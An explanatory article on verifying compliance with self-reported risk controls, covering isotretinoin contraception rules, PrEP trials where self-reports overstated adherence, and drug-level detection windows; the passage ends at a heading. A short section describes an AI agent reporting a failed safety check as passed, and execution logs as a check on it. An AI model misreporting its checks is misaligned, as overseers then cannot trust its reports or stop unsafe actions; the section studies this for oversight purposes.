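# Verifying compliance with risk controls that depend on a subject's own reports

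## What is a risk control that depends on a subject's own reports?

Isotretinoin is an oral drug for severe acne and a potent teratogen, a substance that damages a developing embryo or fetus. MHRA's *Retinoids (Acitretin, Adapalene, Alitretinoin, Bexarotene, Isotretinoin, Tretinoin, and Tazarotene)* (2019), a letter manufacturers sent to UK prescribers with the medicines regulator's agreement, describes an "extremely high risk" of life-threatening abnormalities in an exposed fetus. Doctors may therefore prescribe the drug to a woman who could become pregnant only if she uses effective contraception from at least a month before treatment until at least a month after it.

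A patient who must avoid pregnancy does most of what is required at home. If she relies on the contraceptive pill and condoms, she has to take the pill every day and her partner has to use a condom every time, and her doctor sees neither. At the next appointment, the doctor can ask whether they did so and order a pregnancy test. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum I* (2025) also allows a patient to avoid pregnancy by not having sex at all. No pharmacy record or blood test can confirm that, so her own report is the only evidence.

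Many safety measures work this way. A *risk control* is a measure meant to lower the chance or size of a harm. The *subject* is the person, organisation or AI system whose behaviour the control depends on, here the patient. A *self-report* is the subject's own statement about what it did or its current state. *Compliance* is doing what the control requires. Medical writers also call it adherence when the requirement is to take a drug as prescribed.

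The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) uses "risk minimisation measure" for an intervention that aims to prevent adverse reactions to a medicine, or to make them rarer or less serious. The tools it lists for controlling compliance include accrediting hospitals, tracing packs through the supply chain and checking patients' certificates. These tools act mostly on doctors, pharmacies and the movement of the drug. They don't cover what a patient does at home unless a professional supervises the dose.

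To go further, the doctor needs an *indicator*, something measurable from outside that changes with whether the subject complies. *Verification* is checking a self-report against evidence the subject did not create. An *attestation* is a formal declaration that a requirement was met, offered in place of direct evidence. The European Medicines Agency's *Updated measures for pregnancy prevention during retinoid use* contains one, a "risk acknowledgement form" that patient and prescriber go through to confirm that the prescriber gave the right advice and the patient understood it. The form records that conversation, but not whether the patient took her pill three weeks later. National programmes differ in how much testing they combine with such declarations, and *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* places the American one, iPLEDGE, among the strictest.

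### Act, state and harm

Someone who manages a risk control may want to know whether the subject did the required act, whether the intended state came about, or whether the harm occurred. With isotretinoin, the act is using contraception correctly, the state is not being pregnant, and the harm is damage to a fetus. Evidence about one of these settles little about the others, though people easily confuse them because in the ideal case the subject does the act, the state comes about, and no harm occurs.

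A negative pregnancy test is evidence that a woman is not pregnant, but much weaker evidence that she used contraception. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*, a study of Polish dermatology patients, reports that the pregnancy hormone becomes detectable in blood roughly six to eight days after fertilisation, so a test misses a conception from a few days earlier. Most women who skip contraception in a given month do not conceive that month, and they also test negative. A positive test does not prove that a woman skipped contraception either, since contraceptives sometimes fail even when used carefully.

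A pregnancy test can also come too late. It works reasonably well for a pharmacist who needs to know whether a patient is pregnant before handing over the next month's capsules. But a doctor who wants to prevent a pregnancy next month needs to know whether the patient is using contraception, because the drug may already have reached the embryo by the time a test turns positive.

Different measures of compliance can suggest opposite conclusions, as Canadian records show. The research network CNODES studied 59,271 female patients who took isotretinoin in four provinces, where a voluntary programme asks for two reliable forms of contraception. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, which summarises the results, gives oral contraceptive use during treatment as 24.3% to 32.9%. It gives the number of pregnancies as 186 to 367, or 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000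 users, depending on how the researchers defined a pregnancy. Neither figure establishes how many women complied, though the first alone might suggest that most did not and the second that nearly everyone did. The contraceptive figure leaves out condoms, intrauterine devices and abstinence, and the pregnancy count could also be low if many women had sex without reliable contraception but few conceived.

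The same gap appears wherever doctors judge a treatment by its effect. *Medical Measures in Hypertensives Considered Resistant*, which deals with patients whose blood pressure stays high despite treatment, notes that a blood pressure reading reflects the effect of a drug and does not prove that the patient took it. If the drug is failing, the doctor should change it, but if the patient is not taking it, a stronger prescription will go untaken too.

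The US Food and Drug Administration makes this separation in *REMS Logic Model* (2024), its draft guidance for manufacturers on the safety programmes it can require for a risky drug. The guidance distinguishes a programme's own outcome (safer behaviour, for instance) from its impact on patients' health, and sets out all four combinations of good and bad results. If the programme meets its target but patients still come to harm, it may be working as designed without reducing the risk, or the manufacturer may be using the wrong indicators. If the programme misses its target but patients do well, some outside factor may be protecting them, in which case the programme may be unnecessary.

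The guidance also says that when safe behaviour is difficult to measure, manufacturers often measure knowledge instead. A patient who can recite the contraception rules may still not follow them. The FDA cautions that knowledge does not necessarily translate into behaviour, so testing knowledge seems a weak measure of compliance.

### How much each kind of evidence relies on the subject

Suppose the patient has chosen the contraceptive pill as one of her two methods, and her doctor wants to know whether she takes it.

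The simplest way to check compliance is to ask the patient, which relies entirely on her remembering correctly and being willing to say. Asking is also inexpensive, which probably explains why researchers do it so much. Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao (2025), in *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases*, reviewed 314 studies and found that 225 used self-report questionnaires, 19 used electronic monitoring and four used biological tests. An *admission*, a self-report that the subject did not comply or complied only in part, deserves more trust than other answers because it runs against the wish to look good. *Improving antiretroviral therapy adherence in resource‐limited settings at scale* accordingly rates reported missed doses as likely to be accurate, although self-report in general overstates adherence.

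The doctor could instead count the pills left in the pack, which is physical evidence, but the patient has had custody of it. She may not have swallowed the missing pills, and a patient who wants to please can throw some away before the visit, which clinicians call "pill dumping". The patient does not write pharmacy refill records, but they show only that she collected the drug. In one study of inhaler users that Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao tabulate, 97.8% of patients counted as adherent by their refills and 42.7% by electronic monitoring.

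A device log can also record behavior. For example, an electronic cap on a pill bottle stores the date and time of every opening. To fake a good log, a patient would have to open the bottle on schedule for weeks, which is nearly as much trouble as taking the drug. But the log doesn't show whether the patient swallowed the pill. The cap may also change the habit it is meant to measure, since people sometimes behave better when they know a device is recording them.

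When a check relies on a biological trace, the patient provides only a blood or urine sample, which a laboratory tests for the drug or its breakdown products. She cannot easily put these in the sample without taking the drug. A test covers only its *detection window*, the time after an act during which it can still find a trace. *Adherence to oral antineoplastic agents, an overview and meta-analysis* also reports that breakdown products vary between patients and that drug levels do not show when a patient took each dose.

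Another option is *observed dosing*, in which a patient takes or receives a drug in front of a person who records it, in person or by video. Tuberculosis researchers have long used this method, which they call directly observed therapy, or DOT. *The importance of adherence in tuberculosis treatment clinical trials* notes that a health worker who watches each dose in the clinic can count exactly how many the patient took and missed. The method relies on the patient to turn up, takes staff time, and is inconvenient for the patient. If the health worker visits her home or workplace instead, she also loses some confidentiality.

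The limiting case is a control that needs no further action by the subject, such as a contraceptive implant, which works whether or not the woman remembers it. Under the MHRA letter, one "user-independent" method like this is enough, whereas a woman who relies on "user-dependent" methods needs two. The doctor has to establish only whether the device is in place, not whether the woman performed thirty daily acts, and the clinician who fitted it already knows most of the answer. The programme still includes regular pregnancy tests, because a method can fail even when the patient complies.

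This order, from an answer to a witnessed act to the implant, is a presumption to be tested. *Reaching the end of the line*, a study of pill counts by telephone, describes direct methods of measurement as generally more objective but notes that every method has limitations, and Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao find no universally accepted gold standard. Some of their examples are the opposite of what we would expect if patients overstated their adherence in questionnaires. In one study of patients with asthma or chronic lung disease, electronic monitoring classed about 70% as adherent, while a questionnaire classed only 38% to 39% as adherent. Gaps between measures can come from scoring rules as well as from false answers, and scoring may explain part of this one. The study set the threshold at 80% of prescribed doses for the device and at a particular average score for the questionnaire, and these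 thresholds need not be equivalent.

Relying less on the subject does not guarantee better evidence. A doctor's private guess doesn't depend on what the patient says, yet *Medical Measures in Hypertensives Considered Resistant* reports that guesses by healthcare professionals did no better than chance. The length of time the evidence covers also matters. A blood test is hard to fake but may cover only the last few days, while an electronic pill-bottle cap covers every day of the treatment, though a patient could in principle fake its readings.

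### The four outcomes of a check

Testing the order requires a way to score a check. A check either flags a subject or doesn't, and the subject has either complied or not, so there are four possible outcomes. *Sensitivity* is the share of non-compliant subjects that a check flags. *Specificity* is the share of compliant subjects that it leaves unflagged.

An invented example shows why both are needed. Of 100 isotretinoin patients, 20 skipped contraception this month and 80 used it. Four of the 20 became pregnant, as did one of the 80, whose contraception failed. The doctor checks compliance with a pregnancy test, given late enough to detect all five pregnancies.

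| | Did not comply (20) | Complied (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (5) | 4 correct flags | 1 false alarm |
| Not flagged (95) | 16 missed cases | 79 correctly left alone |

As a test for skipped contraception, the pregnancy test has a sensitivity of 4 out of 20, or 20%, and a specificity of 79 out of 80, or about 99%. A negative result lowers the chance that a patient skipped contraception only from 20% to 16 out of 95, or about 17%, so the doctor has learned almost nothing about the act. Yet the same test detected pregnancy perfectly. Sensitivity and specificity depend on what a test is used to detect, and anyone who treats its accuracy for the state (pregnancy) as its accuracy for the act (skipping contraception) will badly overrate the evidence.

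Published figures need care for two further reasons. First, some researchers treat compliant patients as the group to detect, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao list a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 64% for the Medication Adherence Report Scale, a common questionnaire. Depending on the convention, it detects either 77% or 64% of the patients who do not take their drugs. Second, researchers have to decide who really complied before they can calculate either figure. Without a gold standard, a check's measured accuracy is often its agreement with another imperfect check.

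### When the subject is an AI agent

An AI agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, can also be the subject of a risk control. Its operators may require it to run a safety check before continuing, and may learn the result only from its report. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that judges that a required check has failed but reports that it passed. A supervisor who relies on that report may authorise an unsafe action despite having full formal authority to stop the system.

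The nearest counterpart to the electronic cap is the *execution record*, the stored log of an AI system's actions, such as files opened and commands run. If the record shows a failed check but the agent reported a pass, the report is false. Xiao and colleagues argue that the record alone cannot show whether the agent misjudged the result or misreported it, but a supervisor can decide whether to proceed before settling that question. The distinction between act, state and harm is more pressing because it applies here unchanged. A log entry can confirm that the agent ran the check and that the check passed, but the system may still cause the harm if the check tested for the wrong thing.

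## How far do people's reports depart from what they did?

To measure how far self-reports depart from behaviour, researchers have to record what people say and separately test what they did. Several large trials of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) did both. In PrEP, healthy people take a drug before they are exposed to HIV to prevent infection. The drug is usually tenofovir, alone or combined with emtricitabine, and it protects only people who keep taking it.

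*Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015) describes one such trial, VOICE, which enrolled 5,029 women in Uganda, Zimbabwe and South Africa. The women received daily tablets, a daily vaginal gel, or placebo versions. Staff interviewed them about their use every month, had them answer questions on a computer every three months, and counted the products they returned. These measures suggested excellent compliance, which *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence* (Agot, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) gives as 93%. But when laboratories tested blood samples after the trial, they found tenofovir in at most 30% of the plasma samples from women given active tablets.

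Van der Straten, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures*, compared the measures woman by woman in 472 participants who had received an active product. They counted a woman as a non-user only if her drug level was so low that she had probably taken nothing for a week. Even by this lenient standard, 69% of the tablet group and 65% of the gel group were non-users. Their counts for the tablet group also yield the sensitivity and specificity of each measure, if we take the drug level as the truth:

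| Measure (tablet group) | Women it flagged as non-users | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | 11 of 306 | 11 of 208 (5%) | 98 of 98 (100%) |
| Computer interview | 19 of 314 | 19 of 216 (9%) | 98 of 98 (100%) |
| Count of returned tablets | 25 of 305 | 21 of 207 (10%) | 94 of 98 (96%) |

Every woman in the tablet group who admitted taking nothing was telling the truth, but very few non-users admitted it. Combining the three measures in a statistical model hardly helped. For a randomly chosen user and non-user, the combined model for tablets ranks the two correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

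### What the gap did to the trials

The main analysis of VOICE compared all the women assigned to a drug with all the women assigned to placebo, whether or not they took it. Statisticians prefer this *intention-to-treat* analysis because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, whereas people who take their tablets may differ in other ways from people who don't. But the measured effect shrinks when few people take the drug.

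Suppose a drug cuts infections by 90% among people who take it, but only 30% of the drug group do. If takers and non-takers would face the same risk without the drug, infections in the group fall by 27%. An investigator who believed that 90% of the group took the drug would expect a fall of 81%, and would probably conclude from the much smaller fall that the drug was weak.

The dilution in VOICE was probably worse than this because women at higher risk used tenofovir less. Marrazzo and colleagues report that women with characteristics that predict HIV infection were less likely to have the drug in their blood. None of the regimens reduced infections. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping the tenofovir tablets and the gel early because they had no prospect of showing a benefit.

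The same drugs worked in the Partners PrEP trial, which enrolled couples in which only one partner had HIV. *Rethinking HIV prevention to prepare for oral PrEP implementation* reports that the tablets cut infections among women by about 70% compared with placebo, and by about 90% when the drug was detectable in blood. The 70% figure is more reliable because it compares groups formed at random. The article also suggests that tenofovir may reach lower concentrations in vaginal than in rectal tissue, which could leave women less room for missed doses than men who have sex with men. Low use may therefore not fully explain why VOICE failed. Still, because most women in VOICE weren't taking the drug, the trial could provide little evidence about whether it works.

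### FEM-PrEP

A second trial, FEM-PrEP, tested a daily combination tablet in 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania. Its organisers also stopped it early for lack of effect. To get honest answers, interviewers told participants that nobody expected perfect adherence, did not comment on what they heard, and worked separately from the counsellors who encouraged pill-taking.

Agot and colleagues compared reports with drug levels at nearly 1,200 visits by a random sample of 150 women assigned to the active drug. For each claim, they calculated the *positive predictive value*, here the share of visits at which the drug level supported what the woman said or what her pill count implied.

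| Claim | Visits at which it was made | Share of those that drug levels supported |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pill in the past 7 days | 99.6% | 42% |
| Pills on at least 6 of the past 7 days | 94.7% | 38% |
| "Usually" or "always" took pills in the past 4 weeks | 99.1% | 29% |
| Pill count implying no more than one missed day in about 4 weeks | 82% | 26% |

The least demanding claim, taking a single pill in a week, held less than half the time. Support for all four claims generally fell during the trial, from 27–56% at week 4 to 23–30% by week 52. Agot and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because women stopped taking the pills but kept reporting as before, rather than because they became less honest.

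Drug levels are also an imperfect measure of pill use. People absorb and clear the drug at different rates, and a woman who took one pill just before her visit could pass for a regular user (the next section covers how to interpret such levels). Agot and colleagues chose thresholds that a woman who had taken her pills as claimed should have reached with reasonable certainty, so if the comparison is wrong, it probably understates the misreporting.

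### Why pill counts failed

A pill count looks more objective than an interview because a pharmacist does the counting. In both trials, the pharmacist subtracted the pills a woman returned from those she had received and treated the difference as the number she had used.

Calculating adherence from returned pills can't detect pill dumping, because even an accurate count includes only the pills participants choose to return. AVAC's *Adherence Metrics in the Oral PrEP Clinical Trials* (2017), a review by an HIV-prevention organisation, reports that participants in the FEM-PrEP trial hid or disposed of unused pills to appear adherent.

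The pill counts had a little value. In FEM-PrEP, they implied near-perfect use at 82% of visits, while women said they usually or always took their pills at 99%. Some women evidently did return leftover pills. But a count that implied near-perfect use was less likely to be right than any of the spoken claims, partly because near-perfect use over four weeks is a harder standard to meet than one pill in a week.

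Other trials had the same problem. In one cited by Agot and colleagues, pill counts put adherence to acyclovir, a herpes drug, at 90%, while urine tests found the drug in 55% of participants. These figures measure slightly different things, since the first is a share of pills and the second is a share of people with recent traces of the drug, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

Electronic pill-bottle caps did better. AVAC found no PrEP study in which cap readings failed to track the drug's effectiveness, although many studies reported that participants used the caps incorrectly or disliked them. Participants can't change a cap's log on the morning of a visit, as they can a pill count.

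### How much the gap varies

VOICE and FEM-PrEP are extreme cases. Van der Straten and colleagues put the gap between self-report and drug levels at more than 50% in both trials, but at 14% to 16% in two successful trials, Partners PrEP and TDF2. Outside HIV prevention, the gaps are often moderate.

*Overreporting of adherence to hepatitis C direct-acting antiviral therapy* (Lopes, Pericot-Valverde and colleagues, 2024) analysed 493 participants in HERO, a US trial of hepatitis C treatment for people who inject drugs. Participants took a 12-week course from electronic blister packs, which recorded when someone removed each dose. Three times during treatment, they marked on a scale from 0 to 100% how much of their medication they had taken in the past 30 days. They reported 95.1% on average, and the packs recorded 76.0%.

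Self-reports in HERO were still somewhat informative about adherence. Each additional percentage point of reported adherence was associated with about 0.7 points more in the packs' records. The 26 people who reported adherence below 80% overstated it by an average of 5 points, compared with 17 points for those who reported 100%. A doctor relying on these reports would therefore have noticed many of the patients who admitted poor adherence but missed those who did not report it.

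Like a bottle cap, a blister pack can't record whether someone swallowed a dose, so the true gap could be larger. It could also be smaller if some packs failed to record doses. But the cure rates suggest that the readings reflected real differences in adherence. Among people who overstated their adherence by 25 points or more, 86.7% were cured, compared with 95.8% of the rest.

In *Self-reported versus ‘true’ adherence in heart failure patients* (2012), Nieuwenhuis, Jaarsma and colleagues report that all 37 patients said they "always" took their medication, but data from electronic bottle caps showed that 76% were adherent. This is a share of patients, whereas the 76% in HERO is an average share of doses. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues called a patient adherent if the cap data reached 88%, a threshold that earlier research had linked to better survival without further cardiac events. On average,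 the patients took 94% of their prescribed doses. The gap between the patients' reports and the cap data is therefore 24 percentage points if we count patients, or 6 if we count doses.

The sample was also unusual in that it excluded 137 patients who kept their medicines in a pill organiser. The cap only records when the bottle is opened, so it can't track daily doses for someone who takes out a week's pills at once. Nobody knows whether those patients reported their habits more or less accurately than those included.

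Self-reports can be close to accurate on average and still fail to identify who is complying. *Clinical, demographic, and pharmacological predictors of medication adherence to disease-modifying therapies* (Thavarajasingam, Fricke and Krauth, 2026) compared self-reports with dispensing records for German patients with multiple sclerosis. The patients reported 95.9% adherence on average, and the records implied 88.4%. Yet the correlation between the two measures was only 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both rank patients identically. One reason is that 77% of patients reported perfect adherence, which left little variation to compare. Some of the disagreement may also come from the records, which show what patients collected rather than what they took.

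### When self-report proved accurate

Partners PrEP is the best example of self-reports proving accurate. Van der Straten and colleagues describe misreporting in that trial as minimal, because drug levels, electronic monitoring and the participants' accounts all indicated high adherence. Agreement with two other measures supports the self-reports more strongly than agreement with any one imperfect measure would.

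Partners PrEP differed from VOICE mainly in that its participants took the drug. Each of them had a partner known to have HIV, which presumably made the risk hard to forget. When nearly everyone complies, self-report will look accurate even if the few who don't comply all lie about it. Suppose 95 of 100 people take a drug, and the other five admit non-use at the same 9% rate as non-users in VOICE's computer interviews. Self-report will then be right about roughly 95 people. In VOICE, where most women were non-users, that rate of admission meant the computer interview was right about only 38% of the tablet group. Partners PrEP is therefore good evidence that self-report can give an accurate average, but weak evidence that non-compliant people will admit it.

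Lopes and colleagues describe an even closer match in a study of US veterans with hepatitis C by Burton and colleagues, where self-report and pill counts never differed by more than one percentage point. Lopes and colleagues suggest that the population and having an interviewer help patients with the scale may have contributed. But a patient who wants to look good can adjust both the self-report and the pill count.

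### Four causes of misreporting

*Assessing Deception in Questionnaire Surveys With Eye-Tracking* divides answering a survey question into five stages, from interpreting the question to editing the answer. It places the wish to look good at the editing stage, whereas poor recall affects the answer earlier, when people try to retrieve the memory. A diary or a shorter recall period may therefore help someone who has forgotten, but will do little for someone who has decided not to tell.

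*Poor recall* can make a report wrong without any dishonesty. People who forget a tablet often don't remember forgetting it, so they may sincerely believe they never miss one. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues think this may explain some of the inaccurate reports from their heart-failure patients, though they cannot distinguish it from reluctance to admit a lapse. Poor recall does not explain VOICE well, because many women there reported using the product every day for the past week when their samples showed no sign of any use. Someone who took no doses all week is unlikely to forget that, though she might lose track of one or two missed doses.

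*Wanting to please* means giving the answer the listener seems to hope for. If it were the main cause of inaccurate reports in VOICE, women should have admitted more to a computer than to an interviewer. But computer interviews matched the drug levels for 38% of the tablet group, barely more than the 36% for face-to-face interviews. The women may not have regarded the computer as private, however, since the trial's staff would still receive their answers.

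*Fear of losing a benefit* fits that result better. Van der Straten and colleagues cite interviews in which women said they had joined VOICE for good health care and regular HIV testing but were afraid of the products, which contained drugs also used to treat HIV. They might have lost their place in the trial if they had admitted this. In FEM-PrEP, women who said they had misreported gave fear of being scolded or dropped from the trial as key reasons. Three of 63 HIV-negative women admitted misreporting in interviews during the trial, compared with 10 of 54 in exit interviews after the decision to stop it. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with women becoming more candid once they had less to lose.

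*Deliberate concealment* goes further than a flattering answer, because the person knows the truth and acts to hide it, for instance by throwing pills away. Either of the previous two motives can lead to it. In *Perspectives of US women participating in a candidate PrEP study*, 21% of 130 women said they had intentionally overstated their adherence at least some of the time. This figure is itself self-reported and is probably too low.

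FEM-PrEP also found a pattern that may reflect concealment and is relevant to isotretinoin. Women who chose the contraceptive pill when they enrolled had about twice the odds of misreporting their use of the study drug, and they also had very high pregnancy rates. Agot and colleagues suspect that these women were hiding missed doses of both the pill and the study drug.

### Experiments that separate memory from editing

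Observational studies can't easily distinguish these causes, because any of them can produce the same false answer. An experiment can distinguish them better by changing people's incentive to be honest without changing what they remember.

In a *bogus pipeline* experiment, researchers lead people to believe that a machine can detect lies. *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review, describes a version by Ward and King. The experimenter taped sensors to each participant's cheek and wrist and connected the sensors to a machine that lit up. The experimenter told the control group that the sensors measured muscle activity, and told the other group that they detected muscle movements linked to deception. The second group also took a fake calibration test to make this convincing. Because participants are assigned at random, both groups should remember their past equally well. If the group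 told about lie detection admits to more, at least some people in the control group were deliberately underreporting.

The results are mixed. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* reports that a meta-analysis found no improvement in disclosure of alcohol and marijuana use. In a later experiment by Tourangeau and colleagues, the method increased reports of sensitive behaviour, including drinking and illicit drug use. In another, pregnant women who believed the check worked were nearly twice as likely to report drinking alcohol. The method may work best when the truth is especially shameful, but there are too few studies to establish that.

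A positive result is easier to interpret than a null one. If the fake machine doesn't change people's reports, they may have been honest already, forgotten what they did, or not believed in the machine. The method also can't distinguish a wish to please from fear of losing a benefit, because the threat of exposure discourages misreporting for either reason. It depends on deceiving participants, which raises ethical problems and would be hard to sustain in a trial lasting years.

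Changing the interviewer is a gentler way to test whether people edit their answers. *Family Planning for Strangers* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned respondents either a local interviewer or an outsider. Respondents reported higher contraceptive use to outsiders. Memory can't explain this difference, because the interviewers were assigned at random. The difference alone doesn't show which answers were closer to the truth, so the researchers had to add questions that tempted people to describe themselves as implausibly perfect.

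### What VOICE participants said when they saw their results

A real test result is more persuasive than a fake machine. After VOICE, researchers showed some former participants their own drug levels and discussed the results. *Disclosure of pharmacokinetic drug results to understand nonadherence* (van der Straten, Montgomery and colleagues, 2015) concludes that this "seemingly promoted candid discussions" about not using the products. Women at all drug levels suggested that future trials monitor levels in real time and give participants feedback.

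Musara, Montgomery and colleagues (2018), in *How presentation of drug detection results changed reports of product adherence*, compared the accounts 44 women gave in interviews before and after seeing their results. They concluded that objective measures may lead to more accurate reporting, and recommended testing this in future trials. That seems right, because a second conversation may draw out more than a first whether or not the interviewer brings test results, and by then the women no longer risked being removed from the VOICE trial.

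The women's proposal is harder to carry out in a placebo-controlled trial than in ordinary care. Agot and colleagues warn that counselling participants on their individual drug levels could reveal who is receiving the drug. They suggest telling all participants how well the group as a whole is adhering.

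## What can a biological test show about compliance?

The drug levels that contradicted participants' reports in VOICE and FEM-PrEP also need interpreting. A laboratory measures how much tenofovir a blood sample contains. To infer from this whether a woman took her tablets, a researcher has to make assumptions about her body, the sample and the test.

### From the dose to the conclusion

When a woman swallows a tablet, the drug has to pass from her gut into her blood. Anyone who interprets her test result assumes that she absorbed a typical amount. The FDA label for Viread, a brand of tenofovir tablet, gives an average peak concentration of 0.30 micrograms per millilitre, about an hour after a dose on an empty stomach. The peak varies between people, and a high-fat meal raises it by about 14% and total exposure by about 40%.

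The researcher assumes that her body then clears tenofovir at a typical speed. The kidneys clear most of the drug, so poor kidney function can keep levels high, as can some other medicines, including the herpes drug acyclovir and high doses of anti-inflammatory painkillers. A woman who clears tenofovir slowly will look more compliant than she is.

Next, a nurse collects a sample, and the researcher assumes that it came from the right person and that the drug reaches the fluid being tested. The second assumption fails for saliva tests of tenofovir, an HIV drug. *Oral Fluid Concentrations of Tenofovir and Emtricitabine for Monitoring HIV Antiretroviral Adherence* reports on 22 trial participants who took their doses under observation. Tenofovir was detectable in only 10% of the saliva samples they gave within 24 hours of a dose, so the test would have wrongly flagged the other 90% as missed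 doses.

The laboratory compares the level with a threshold, which has to suit the particular drug. Tenofovir comes in an older form, tenofovir disoproxil, and a newer one, tenofovir alafenamide. *Tenofovir, emtricitabine, lamivudine and dolutegravir concentrations in plasma and urine* (Else, Dickinson and colleagues, 2024) found tenofovir levels about 80% lower in people taking the newer form. It warns that a urine threshold set for the older form could wrongly flag people who take the newer one faithfully.

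Finally, inferring behaviour from the result assumes that nothing else explains it, but the drug may have come from another source. *Pre‐exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England* reports testing donated blood for tenofovir and emtricitabine, and notes that the test cannot distinguish PrEP from HIV treatment or from the emergency course taken after a possible exposure.

### How long a dose stays detectable

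The detection window follows from how quickly the body clears a drug. The *half-life*, h, is the time in which the level falls by half. If the level starts at C0 and h stays constant, the level after time t is:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

The window closes when the level reaches L, the lowest level the laboratory can detect. Setting C(t) equal to L and solving for t gives:

t = h × log2(C0/L)

The logarithm is the number of times the starting level can halve before it reaches L. For tenofovir, the FDA label gives a peak of 300 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) and a half-life of about 17 hours. Marrazzo and colleagues used a limit of 0.31 ng/mL in VOICE. The peak is about 968 times that limit, which allows about 9.92 halvings, so the window is 17 × 9.92, or about 169 hours. That is almost exactly a week, which explains the one-week cut-off that van der Straten and colleagues used.

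A less sensitive test detects a drug for less time after a dose. The blood-donor study used a limit of 1 ng/mL and treated a negative result as evidence that the donor had not taken PrEP in the previous five days. *Comparing pharmacologic measures of tenofovir exposure* used a limit of 10 ng/mL and took a measurable level to mean a dose within 48 to 72 hours.

| Lowest level detected | Window by the formula | Window the researchers used |
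|---|---|---|
| 0.31 ng/mL | 7.0 days | 7 days |
| 1 ng/mL | 5.8 days | 5 days |
| 10 ng/mL | 3.5 days | 2 to 3 days |

The starting level has little effect on the detection window. If a woman's peak were 210 ng/mL instead of 300, her window in VOICE would shrink by only about nine hours. The drug's half-life in her body matters much more because the window is proportional to it. *Comparison of adherence measurement tools used in a pre-exposure prophylaxis demonstration study* gives a half-life range of 12.0 to 25.7 hours, so the VOICE window could be anywhere from 5 days to nearly 11. A woman who clears the drug quickly could therefore take a tablet six days before her visit and still be counted as having taken nothing all week.

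The formula also simplifies how tenofovir leaves the blood. The level drops quickly at first as the drug spreads into tissues, then more slowly as the drug seeps back. Else and colleagues gave 14 people the older form of tenofovir daily for 15 days and tracked their levels after the last dose. The average level fell from a peak of 287 ng/mL to 67 after 24 hours, whereas a constant 17-hour half-life would have left about 115. Later the half-life lengthened to about 27 hours. Applying this slower rate to their model's estimate of 6.5 ng/mL at four days, a regular user would stay above the VOICE limit for about nine days after the last dose.

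Neither complication makes the women's reports in VOICE credible. Even with a 12-hour half-life, the formula gives roughly 75 ng/mL in the blood of a woman who took a tablet yesterday, more than 200 times the limit. An estimate of someone's last dose based on the test can be off by a few days, but a daily user is very unlikely to test as a non-user. *Model-based predictions of protective HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis adherence levels in cisgender women* reaches a similar conclusion by simulation: people without detectable tenofovir had taken it at most once a week.

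A detectable level is harder to interpret, because a single tablet in the past week can produce one. A level of 40 ng/mL or more, which researchers often take as a sign of daily use, is consistent with daily use but doesn't prove it. It mainly shows that someone took a tablet in the past day or two. Daily takers in the study by Else and colleagues averaged 67 ng/mL one day after their last dose, and the model's estimate for them after two days is 27 ng/mL.

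### Why blood spots and hair show an average

Researchers can check compliance over a longer period by measuring a substance that stays in the body longer. Red blood cells convert tenofovir into tenofovir diphosphate, which has a half-life of about 17 days, compared with 17 hours for tenofovir. To measure it, a laboratory dries a few drops of blood on a card and punches out a small disc to test.

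With a 17-day half-life, about 4% of the marker disappears each day, so each new dose adds to what remains of many earlier ones. Someone who takes a tablet every day eventually carries the equivalent of 25 doses. Missing one dose lowers that total by about 4%, and taking one after a long gap adds the same amount. A blood spot therefore reflects average use over weeks, whereas most of the drug in plasma shortly after a dose comes from that dose.

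Because the marker accumulates slowly, it reaches only about 68% of its eventual level after four weeks of perfect compliance, and about 90% after eight weeks. A clinic that applied the usual threshold at four weeks would underestimate the compliance of a new patient who had never missed a tablet.

An average also hides the pattern of use. Someone who took every tablet but stopped 17 days ago has about the same level as someone who has taken half the tablets throughout. A second marker, emtricitabine triphosphate, can distinguish them. It comes from emtricitabine, the other drug in the combination tablet, and is found in the same blood spot. *High adherence to oral daily PrEP in a real-world implementation project* reports a half-life of about 1.5 days for this marker, so almost none would remain in the person who stopped.

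In *Evaluating adherence in an active-controlled HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis trial (PrEPVacc)*, Kansiime, Hansen and colleagues (2025) tested blood spots from 290 participants in Uganda, Tanzania and South Africa at about week eight. The long-lived marker suggested that only 22% were averaging two or more tablets a week. Combining the markers showed that 85 people (29%) had a low average but clear signs of a recent dose. Some of them may have taken a tablet because a visit was coming up, which a later section discusses, and others may have restarted.

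Hair can provide a chronological record of drug use. *Uptake, engagement, and adherence to pre-exposure prophylaxis offered after population HIV testing* analysed the centimetre nearest the scalp, which reflects about the last four weeks. Segments further from the scalp cover earlier months, so a laboratory can sometimes estimate when a person stopped taking the drug. In *Strong Relationship between Oral Dose and Tenofovir Hair Levels*, a randomised trial, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014) found that tenofovir levels in hair closely follow the dose.

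| Sample | What it contains | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma | Tenofovir | Doses in the past few days, up to about a week |
| Urine | Tenofovir, at over 100 times the plasma level | Doses in the past few days |
| Dried blood spot | Tenofovir diphosphate | Average use over 4 to 8 weeks |
| Dried blood spot | Emtricitabine triphosphate | Doses in the past 2 to 7 days |
| Hair | Tenofovir | Average use, about a month per centimetre |

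### How accurate are these tests?

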